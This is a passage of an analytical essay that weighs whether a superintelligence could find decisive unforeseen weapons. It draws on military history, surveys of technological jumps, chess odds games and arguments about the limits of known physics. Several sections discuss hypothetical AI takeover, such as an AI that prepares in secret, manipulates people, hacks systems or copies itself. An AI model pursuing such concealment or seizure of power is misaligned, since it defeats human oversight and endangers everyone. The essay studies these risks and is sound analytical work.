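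By then researchers outside government had independently discovered the same things. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a method equivalent to Cocks's followed in 1977. Britain kept its invention secret for more than twenty years but was ahead for only about seven years on the idea and four on the method. An invention can remain secret long after it has stopped being an advantage, so people who worry about hidden breakthroughs should consider the two periods separately.

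### When one side is far behind

Surprise weapons are usually countered, but this depends on both sides being able to develop countermeasures. At Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener faced about 52,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of the Mahdist state. Kitchener's army had modern rifles, artillery, Maxim machine guns and gunboats on the Nile. It killed around 11,000 of the Khalifa's men in a morning and lost 48 dead and fewer than 400 wounded.

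The Mahdists knew what weapons Kitchener was bringing to Omdurman, so there was little technological surprise. They had owned rifles and artillery for years and had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883, but they could not make or buy enough weapons to match Kitchener's. They made this disadvantage much worse by choosing to attack across open ground in daylight. Kitchener was able to bring his machine guns from Egypt only because he had built a railway across the desert to supply his army.

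A poorer country could sometimes close such a gap by importing weapons. Two and a half years earlier, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army of up to 100,000, most of them with imported rifles, had defeated fewer than 20,000 troops under Italian command. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years.

The Spanish conquests involved a larger surprise. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, the Aztecs had never seen a horse, a steel sword or a gun. Nobody in Mexico could have described these weapons beforehand, so they were unforeseeable there in the strict sense. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men.

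Writers on AI often compare superintelligence to past conquests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower its rivals as completely as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence written with extensive help from AI, adds the Normans, the Portuguese and the British in Australia. These examples show that a stronger side can take over a weaker one, but not how often this happens, because the author chose them to illustrate takeovers.

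The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more careful argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), though he warned that he was not a historian. He tested the idea that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet he took control of key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in a few years. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are better, but not enormously so.

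The later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. The Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spanish were nearly wiped out several times.

One reply is that disease was the main reason the American empires fell. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and much of the population. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the American empires far stronger than the invaders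 on paper. His critics thought that a society that loses that many people may be unable to organise resistance at all, so its strength could fall by much more than 90 percent.

A second reply is that most of the conquerors were local. Kokotajlo himself put the share of native allies in Cortés's army at 98 percent. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. The historian Matthew Restall has stressed that such peoples were looking for allies. From their point of view, they were using a few hundred foreigners to defeat an old enemy.

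The importance of local allies fits Kokotajlo's argument about diplomacy well, but it makes the conquests weaker evidence about weapons. Horses and steel helped a small group survive long enough to find allies, but they probably would not have defeated either empire without those allies. The count should also include the conquests that failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen Spanish parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

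The two uses of the analogy also differ on the size of the Spanish advantage, which *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as overwhelming and Kokotajlo considers fairly modest. If he is right, an AI system might not need an unforeseen weapon to take power, and the probability of takeover would depend less on whether such weapons exist.

### What military scholars conclude about technology

Hariri and Wingender note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* that scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason a few European countries came to dominate the world. Scholars who study battles between similar armies usually consider technology less important.

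Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than its equipment. Since about 1918, successful armies have used what he calls the modern system. They spread out, use cover, suppress the enemy with fire while they move, and hold reserves behind the front. An army that does this well can survive against much better weapons, while an army that does it badly suffers more as the weapons it faces improve.

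Biddle's best-known evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which fewer than one in 3,000 soldiers of the American-led coalition died. Many people credited precision weapons and stealth aircraft for the low losses. Biddle used computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, to test what would have happened if the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly or if the Americans had lacked some of their equipment. In the simulations, either change raised American losses sharply. He concluded that advanced technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes.

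Biddle's argument explains Omdurman well, but it is less useful for a weapon that works in an entirely new way. Cover and dispersion protect soldiers from bullets and shells because armies have learned over a century what those weapons do. The same tactics might be useless against one that works differently.

Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and historian, reached a similar conclusion. He knew of no weapon, except strategic nuclear weapons, that had changed the balance of power by itself before armies built new tactics around it. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reports his finding that average daily casualty rates in battle have fallen since 1600, with exceptions in the nineteenth century, although weapons have become far more lethal. Soldiers adapted by changing how they fought. Dupuy found only six tactical systems in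 history, from Alexander the Great's to the German blitzkrieg, in which weapons and tactics fitted together so well that an army won decisively with few losses.

One exception in several thousand years could mean that such weapons are very rare. But the exception is recent and came soon after science had begun to discover new sources of energy. If scientific discovery produces these weapons, we can infer little about the future from the centuries of swords and muskets.

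### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' wider survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), gives an idea of how often any technology moves far ahead of its past trend. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconducting. As with explosives, it measured each jump by the number of years of progress at the old rate that the jump equalled. A jump counted as large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

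Fifteen of the 38 trends contained at least one large jump, but many of these jumps looked doubtful. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. On average, about 1.4 percent of new records were jumps of this kind.

Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and asked the public to suggest more. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. In the online discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant objects to picking the measure and the period to fit a story. The participant was criticizing people who explain jumps away, but the objection applies equally to people who look for them.

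Three of the ten events were weapons: the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War. Grace writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the Paris Gun could send a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record she knew of was about one mile. By AI Impacts' figures, that was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. The gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away for several months in 1918 and killed about 250 people, but it did not affect the outcome of the war.

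The intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump, because a ballistic missile has to fly at roughly 7,000 knots to get across at all. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957, and the United States flew its own before the end of the year.

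A large jump is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a weapon decisive. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks, partly because its infantry had breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could reload quickly while lying down. AI Impacts found no jump in the firing rate of guns when such rifles appeared, because other guns already fired about as fast. Austria knew about the Prussian rifle, having seen it in action two years earlier, but lost the war before it could re-equip. The clearest way for a weapon to overcome the usual countermeasures is to win the war before the enemy can adopt them.

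The survey's results may also help explain why jumps so rarely decide conflicts. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the V-2 and the Paris Gun fit the pattern, since both reached record heights but neither was very useful for winning a war.

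### Wonder weapons that failed

People remember the weapons that worked, so a fair count has to include the ones that disappointed or never appeared. In the 1920s and 1930s, several inventors claimed to have built a death ray. The British Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, and nobody collected the money. In 1935 the ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether a death ray was possible. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it was not, and the two men suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead. Britain had a chain of radar stations by the start of the Second World War.

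Japan released about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons towards North America in 1944 and 1945. They took the United States by surprise and killed six people, all at one picnic in Oregon. In 1983 the United States began a programme to defend itself against nuclear missiles, partly with lasers and other beam weapons. Tracy notes that defence circles remained enthusiastic even though critics pointed out that many of the necessary technologies did not exist in the laboratory. None of the beam weapons entered service.

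Russia's Kinzhal missile worked, but not as well as advertised. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that no defence could stop. Russia first used it against Ukraine in March 2022, and in May 2023 Ukraine announced that it had shot one down with an American Patriot system.

Inventors have good reason to exaggerate a weapon because they want money, and the governments that own it may want to frighten their rivals. *On Flexibility* reports that Handel divided deception about military strength into hiding it and inflating it, with the supposed Soviet leads in bombers and missiles in the 1950s as examples of inflation. Rumours of a wonder weapon are therefore weak evidence that one exists, but a lack of rumours is also weak evidence that none exists, as nerve agents show.

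No complete list of promised weapons exists, and the famous cases below are far from a random sample. They leave out weapons that failed quietly and any that governments still keep secret.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Time to countermeasure | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquest of Mexico, 1519–21 | Horses, steel and guns unknown to the Aztecs | No equal weapons before defeat | Helped, with local allies and disease |
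| Prussian rifle, 1866 | None; Austria knew the weapon | Too late for the war | Helped |
| Omdurman, 1898 | None; large gap in arms | None during the campaign | Yes, with the railway and Mahdist tactics |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Known idea, unexpected use | Days for crude protection, about ten weeks for hoods | No |
| Tanks, 1916 | New device | Months for bullets and guns, under two years for an anti-tank rifle | No; useful by 1918 |
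| Paris Gun, 1918 | Known type, unexpected range | None before the war ended | No |
| Enigma codebreaking, 1940–45 | Hidden ability | None that lasted | Disputed; probably shortened the war |
| Chaff, 1943 | Known to both sides, unexpected use | Weeks to months | No |
| V-2 rocket, 1944 | New device, expected by British intelligence | No interception; launching areas overrun after about six months | No |
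| German nerve agents, 1936–45 | Unknown to the Allies | Never tested | Never used |
| Balloon bombs, 1944–45 | New device | Hardly needed | No |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Secret development of a known possibility | No direct defence; Soviet copy after four years | Probably, with the Soviet entry into the war |
| Stinger missile, 1986 | Unexpected weapon in guerrilla hands | About 18 months | Disputed |
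| American beam weapons, 1983 onwards | Promised | Never needed | Never in service |
| Kinzhal missile, 2022 | Performance below claims | About 14 months | No |

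## The argument that a superintelligence would find weapons we cannot imagine

Near-equal opponents have usually countered each other's surprise weapons, because one side's engineers could work out what the other side's engineers had done. Some writers on AI think a superintelligence would put an end to this. Their argument has four premises:

1. People have not yet discovered most of the technologies that are physically possible.
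2. Some of the undiscovered technologies are dangerous.
3. A researcher far better than any human would find them sooner than people would.
4. Some of them would defeat the defences that exist at the time.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence would probably obtain weapons that nobody today can describe.

Each premise is plausible on its own. Scientists made so many discoveries in the last century that many more probably remain, and nuclear fission shows that a discovery can be dangerous. But the conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because the premises may be true of different technologies. For example, the discoveries a superintelligence makes early might be harmless, and the ones that would defeat present defences might be the hardest to make.

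The chance that a superintelligence would find a technology that defeats present defences depends heavily on how many such technologies exist. Suppose it finds a random half of all undiscovered technologies before people can prepare new defences. If only one of them would defeat present defences, the superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If there are ten, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent. Nobody knows whether the real number is zero, one or several thousand. A real search would also not be random, because a system searching for a weapon would look in the most promising places.

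### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers", tasks at which an AI system might be far better than people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He thought technology research, which includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, could give a system a powerful military force. In his example of a takeover, the system prepares in secret and then attacks everywhere at once with tiny machines. He added that a system this good at research could probably think of something more effective.

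Bostrom also suggested judging such stories by the rule that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan if people today can already see why it would fail. This is sensible, since a strong chess program does not fall into traps that a beginner can see. But under this rule, finding a fault in a particular plan never counts against the conclusion, because the rule assumes that a better plan exists and that the system would have chosen it.

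Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence with its own aims would defeat humanity, and that we can know this without knowing how it would win. Like other writers, they compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. They also tell a story in which an AI system wins partly by using an engineered disease, but they do not offer it as a prediction.

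Yudkowsky has elsewhere used the example of a medieval craftsman who is shown the complete design of an air conditioner. The craftsman would still not expect cold air to come out, because he would not know that a gas cools when it expands. This illustrates an unforeseen weapon in the strict sense well, since the craftsman does not know about the physical effect or the device. But people in medieval times knew very little physics, so the example does not show whether people today are as ignorant of anything that could make a weapon.

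*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a more modest claim. After describing the dangers they can think of, they warn that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". In support, they suppose that the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in ten years, and say that many of the largest challenges would have been nowhere near foreseeable, even to someone trying hard to predict them. But the passage is about new technologies in general, and most of those could be unimagined even if most of the serious weapons are already on the list.

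Mitre, who was giving the Senate his own views rather than RAND's, claimed even less. He said only that AGI "might" produce a wonder weapon, and his example, a cyberattack, was one that people already foresee. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that it could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He also said that, historically, adopting a military technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. If so, even a real wonder weapon might give its inventor less of an advantage than the term suggests.

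Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends more on unforeseen methods than Mitre's does, though even they think known routes such as disease might be enough. They and Bostrom appeal to unimagined weapons mainly to answer people who object to the specific weapons they describe.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky calls the idea behind his confidence Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped to found, as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident that we can predict exactly what it will do and more confident about the final result.

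The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves because, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Yet the programmers knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it might succeed.

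*What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares a champion with an opponent who picks reasonable-looking moves at random. Both are hard to predict, but only the champion's moves will turn out to be surprisingly good. Being unable to predict a player's moves is therefore not enough reason to expect good ones; we also need to know something about how the player chooses.

In chess we know a great deal about this, because players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average,

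1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. A player 400 points weaker should score about one point in eleven games. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* (2023), a post by the blogger titotal, applies this to the author, then rated about 1100, and Stockfish 14, a leading chess program. The chance of beating it came out at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 2,450 points.

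Nobody has played 1.3 million games to test the estimate, but it has some support because a chain of opponents connects the two players. Club players lose to masters, masters lose to grandmasters, and grandmasters lose to programs, with thousands of results at every step.

No such chain connects people to a superintelligence in war or weapons research. A superintelligence defined as something that beats people at everything would win by definition, but one could then doubt that such a thing can exist. If the word instead means a system that does far better research than people, the prediction that it would win a war needs separate evidence.

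A superintelligence might also defeat humanity without finding a new weapon, by persuading people, breaking into computers or using an ordinary weapon at the right moment. Even a conclusive argument that it would win would therefore not show that unforeseen weapons would play a part.

### When skill stops mattering

In some games a superintelligence would have no advantage. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, and a child can learn the right replies. Two players who know those replies always draw, however intelligent one of them is.

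Draughts (checkers) is a more worrying case. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Skill in draughts has a ceiling, as it does in tic-tac-toe, but the best human players are below it, and a program that plays perfectly can still beat them whenever they make a mistake. A ceiling on skill protects people only if they are close to it.

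War has far more possible moves than either game. So does a real contest over tic-tac-toe, because one player could bribe the other or distract them while changing the board. People who defend themselves by making a system simple, for example by disconnecting a computer from every network, are trying to make part of a war more like tic-tac-toe. This works only if the other side can't make moves outside the simple game.

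### Chess with missing pieces

Most people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity accept that it would be cleverer, but point out that people would start with the armies, factories and power stations. Chess players can test how far skill makes up for a disadvantage by playing at odds, which means the stronger player starts without some pieces.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes titotal's games against Stockfish, which started without a rook, a large handicap. It took titotal about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to win. The result is encouraging for humans because the extra rook turned a one-in-a-million chance of winning into something a determined amateur could do in about 50 games.

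But Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is far behind, it rates every move as losing, and its ratings do little to favor the moves that would confuse a person. Programmers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds against people who make human mistakes, and humans do much worse against it.

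Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 serious games, played on 29 November 2025, in which the program started without a rook. The human players had an average rating of 2166, well above an ordinary club player, and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The program used only a few seconds a move and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In every game a human won, the human's accuracy was at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish. Some people lost with 90 to 92 percent accuracy.

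In faster games, the program can start without a rook and still beat almost anyone. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did little better. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he lost a match 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, after losing an earlier one 14 to 2 with an extra knight. With an extra queen, he drew a match of even shorter games.

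The program's largest recent test was a prize challenge in which it gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Strong players normally resign in such a position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that the program scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong titled players, so the organiser gave everyone an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in fast chess, finished with a winning score. He won 20 to 14 after a losing first day.

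Chess programs have quickly become better at playing without a knight against people. The grandmaster David Smerdon beat a program called Komodo 5 to 1 with an extra knight, according to a 2020 headline in the *'AI chess' directory* on gwern.net. By late 2025, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs, estimated that a player would need a rating of about 2600, higher than that of most grandmasters, to break even with an extra knight in a long game. His estimate is uncertain because the Jerusalem event included only two games at knight odds. The programs improved partly by getting better at exploiting people, as well as by getting better at ordinary chess.

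### What carries over to war

The chess results make it hard to argue that having far more resources guarantees victory. The humans knew they were facing a superhuman opponent and started from positions they should have won easily, yet many of them still lost. The program also didn't need to find a brilliant move. In Jerusalem, it kept the positions complicated and gained a little at a time, until one serious mistake made the game close.

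People won by exchanging pieces and steering towards simple endings, where there was less for the program to exploit. They also did much better with more time. Kaufman estimated that the difference between three-minute and ninety-minute games at rook odds was about 600 rating points. If this carries over, governments facing a more capable opponent should keep their important systems simple and avoid having to make rushed decisions.

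The comparison with chess could mislead in either direction. Chess players take turns, and a person with an extra rook cannot use it to switch the program off. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* wrote that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. On the other hand, a chess program cannot copy itself, hide the fact that a game is going on or persuade the enemy's pieces to change sides. An AI system in the real world might do all three.

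Chess also allows far more practice than war. The Leela odds programs had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and every game ended with a clear result that the programmers could learn from, whereas nobody can fight a million wars. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Vietnam War to warn about the lack of such feedback. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in brilliant young analysts known as the Whiz Kids, but they had no reliable way to measure whether they were winning, and the result was a catastrophe. This example shows that intelligence is less useful without good feedback, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the Whiz Kids were not vastly more intelligent than the people they were fighting.

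For unforeseen weapons, the most important difference is that a chess program never invents a piece. It plays only legal moves, which its opponent knows and could have listed in advance. In Sinclair-Desgagné's table of things and properties, it finds excellent uses for the empty boxes but never adds a column. Chess is therefore good evidence that a more capable opponent could combine known weapons and tactics in ways people would fail to anticipate, but it is almost no evidence that there are undiscovered effects a superintelligence could use.

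### Fearon's objection

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that we can define superintelligence well enough to argue about it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he says he thinks we can't usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of. He considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder for a definition, and thinks it would be more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

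Fearon compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. For example, someone suggests that an AI system could take control of another country's nuclear forces through their computers. Fearon replies that the country could disconnect those computers from outside networks. The other person then suggests that the system could brainwash the staff or the country's leaders. Fearon admits he has no answer to this, although he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems of a world where this was possible.

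He objects that the other side can always credit a superintelligence with another power. If people may assume any ability that physics allows, he argues, they can imagine infinitely many terrible threats and no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

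This conclusion is too strong. Infinitely many threats can have a small total probability if their individual probabilities shrink fast enough. If the first has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 2,000, the third 1 in 4,000 and so on, the chance that at least one of them is real is at most 1 in 500. Destroying AI research by force would also carry risks, including war between nuclear-armed states. Fearon is right that no one can decide what to do from a list of possible powers, but that is because the list doesn't include probabilities.

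Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

The general point is correct, as nuclear fission shows, but the virus example is less convincing than it looks, because knowing what a weapon does can matter more for defence than knowing how it works. People used disease as a weapon long before they knew what a virus was. In 1763, during a war with Native Americans, British officers at Fort Pitt gave Delaware envoys blankets and a handkerchief from a smallpox hospital. The officers did not know what caused smallpox, but they knew that it spread and killed, so they could have described the weapon well enough to prepare for it.

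Rendall and his co-authors also answer a slightly different argument from the one Fearon made. They say that he "seems to use" the problem of definition as a reason to discount the threat. Fearon does think wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack, but mainly because of how states could respond to them and keep their ability to retaliate. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act independently, the danger that most concerns Rendall and his co-authors.

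The objection and the reply are compatible. Fearon shows that nobody can plan against, or reason in detail about, a power nobody has described, and the reply shows that this inability is not evidence of safety. Neither argument gives any reason to think the probability of an unforeseen weapon is 1 percent rather than 50 percent.

Rendall and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But a gorilla cannot estimate its chances at all, and if people were that ignorant, they would have no better grounds for saying that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than for saying that it could not. Rendall and colleagues also argue that the possible harm is so great that ignoring the warnings would be foolish even for someone who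 thinks them probably unfounded. That is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but deciding how much to spend on them requires some estimate of the probability.

### Whether the argument supports too much

The four premises about dangerous technologies are not evidence for unimaginable weapons in particular, because the same reasoning supports unimaginable defences about equally well. People have not discovered most possible technologies, some of the undiscovered ones are protective, a far better researcher would find them sooner, and some would defeat the weapons that exist at the time. It would follow that a superintelligence would find defences we cannot imagine.

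Undiscovered technology implies greater danger only if there is reason to think that weapons would arrive before defences or have a larger effect. One possible reason is that an attacker can choose when to strike, while a defender usually has to be ready everywhere. Another is that a weapon may need to work only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to stop. It predicts that a burst of new technology would raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years, although it also says that technology can protect people. If the only superintelligence were hostile, no equally capable researcher would be working on the defences. These reasons are specific enough to debate, but they are not part of the argument's four premises.

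Supporters of the argument would also have less room to change its terms when challenged if they said in advance what abilities they assume and what would change their minds. Suppose AI systems did better research than people for several years and found many new drugs and materials, but every weapon they proposed used effects already in textbooks. That should lower the probability of an unforeseen weapon in the strict sense. If they discovered a powerful new effect that no physicist had suspected, the probability should rise. Someone who would be equally worried in both cases is not basing the worry on evidence about technology.

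Fearon proposed starting with the limits on what a superintelligence could do. It could not travel faster than light. It could not know which way an army would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information. AI Impacts gives a similar example from pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks, and even a superintelligence could not predict where the ball will go next.

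Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design would still need factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. This is a weaker kind of limit, since it might only slow a superintelligence down. The limits on prediction also don't rule out much by themselves. The designers of the atomic bomb succeeded without being able to predict when any particular uranium atom would split.

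## What known physics rules out and what it leaves open

The speed of light and the limits on prediction leave a superintelligence plenty of room to invent weapons. The physicist Sean Carroll argues for a much tighter limit in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), which claims that physicists already know all the basic laws behind the things people meet in daily life. If he is right, nobody could base a weapon on an undiscovered force, because any such force would be too weak or too hard to produce.

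### The laws behind ordinary matter

*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) sets out the argument in full. The laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force except gravity. Gravity is weak almost everywhere except in black holes and the very early universe.

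The claim applies below a certain energy per particle. A chemical reaction typically involves a few electronvolts, and fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 18 million electronvolts. Carroll's definition of everyday life covers energies up to 1 billion electronvolts, which includes the reactions in the Sun and in nuclear bombs. Accelerators have tested the Core Theory up to about 100 billion electronvolts.

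A theory can pass every test and still fail somewhere new. Newton's law of gravity failed for the orbit of Mercury, and physicists could not have told from the law itself where it would fail. Carroll thinks the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory. In such a theory, unknown heavy particles have less influence at low energies. Their influence typically shrinks in proportion to the ratio of the energy of the process to the energy at which the particles appear, or to the square of that ratio. If unknown particles appear only above 100 billion electronvolts, then for a nuclear reaction at 10 million electronvolts the ratio is 1 in 10,000 and its square is 1 in 100 million. For chemistry, both numbers are far smaller.

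There could still be light particles that everyone has missed. But by a rule called crossing symmetry, if a particle interacts with ordinary matter, collisions between ordinary particles can create it. Physicists at a collider near Geneva used such collisions to count the kinds of light particle that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos. They got 2.984, with an uncertainty of about 0.008, which fits the three known kinds of neutrino. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter. Of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with their body. A light particle that escaped the count would interact even more weakly, so it would be even less useful to a weapon designer.

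Experimenters have also looked for new forces. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any undiscovered force between ordinary objects must be weaker than gravity. At the scale of an atom, it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have made the same claim. Carroll's answer to this objection is that anyone could have refuted the claim a century ago, since physics could not then explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010), also a blog post, replies that nobody in 1880 had reason to suspect a problem, though it agrees that Carroll is probably right.

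By 1880 there was already a clue that known physics was incomplete. Lord Kelvin had calculated that the Sun could have been shining for only some tens of millions of years, while the theories of Darwin and many geologists required hundreds of millions. Kelvin concluded that the geologists were wrong, which shows that physicists can have evidence against their laws and explain it away. But that evidence was known and debated, and nobody has found a comparable puzzle in ordinary matter today.

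Carroll expects physicists to find more particles, and dark matter remains unexplained. He also lists ways he could be wrong, such as forces that depend on how a whole object is arranged, although he sees little reason to expect them. His argument rules out nothing above the energies physicists have tested. But cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator can match, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, which is good evidence that such collisions don't set off a disaster.

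In the part of the paper most relevant to weapons, Carroll suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to practical use was the pion, a particle found in 1947. Particles discovered since then either need enormous accelerators and decay almost at once, or interact too weakly to control. Newer inventions, including quantum computers, rely on laws that physicists have known for more than half a century.

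### Whether 1938 could happen again

Carroll's argument would not have ruled out nuclear fission, because fission needed no new force. It only needed neutrons and uranium to behave in a way that nobody had expected. To show that such a surprise is less likely now, we also have to know what nuclei can do.

Physicists know much more about nuclear reactions than they did in 1938. They have measured the masses of more than 2,500 kinds of nuclei, which determine how much energy any change from one to another would release. They have also measured the reactions that matter most for reactors and bombs. An overlooked reaction is still possible, but decades of well-funded work make it less likely.

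Einstein's equation, E = mc², also limits how much energy a given mass of material can release, to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. The figures below assume that all the material reacts, which never happens in a real weapon.

| Source | Share of mass released as energy | TNT equivalent of one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 0.000000005% | 1 kilogram |
| Hydrogen burning in oxygen | 0.000000015% | 3 to 4 kilograms |
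| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% | About 20,000 tonnes |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 0.4% | About 80,000 tonnes |
| Fusion of ordinary hydrogen, as in the Sun | 0.7% | About 150,000 tonnes |
| Antimatter meeting an equal mass of matter | 100% | About 21 million tonnes |

Converting mass entirely to energy, the physical limit, would release only about 1,100 times as much energy per kilogram as fission. A second jump as large as the 20-million-fold one from TNT to fission is therefore impossible. The remaining increase would also matter less, since governments can already build bombs big enough to destroy any city.

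Only antimatter comes near the maximum energy that a given mass can release. A particle of antimatter and its ordinary counterpart destroy each other and convert all their mass to energy, but ordinary matter does not do this on its own. Physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decaying protons and found none, which means that a proton lasts at least 10³⁴ years on average.

Antimatter makes an impractical weapon because nobody can mine it, and making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases. Even with perfect equipment, a large power station would have to run for nearly three years to make enough for the 21-million-tonne explosion in the table. Real accelerators waste almost all the energy they use, and at their present rate a gram would take more than a billion years. The antimatter must also never touch its container. A superintelligence might reduce the waste and storage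 problems, which are partly matters of engineering, but it could not avoid the minimum energy requirement.

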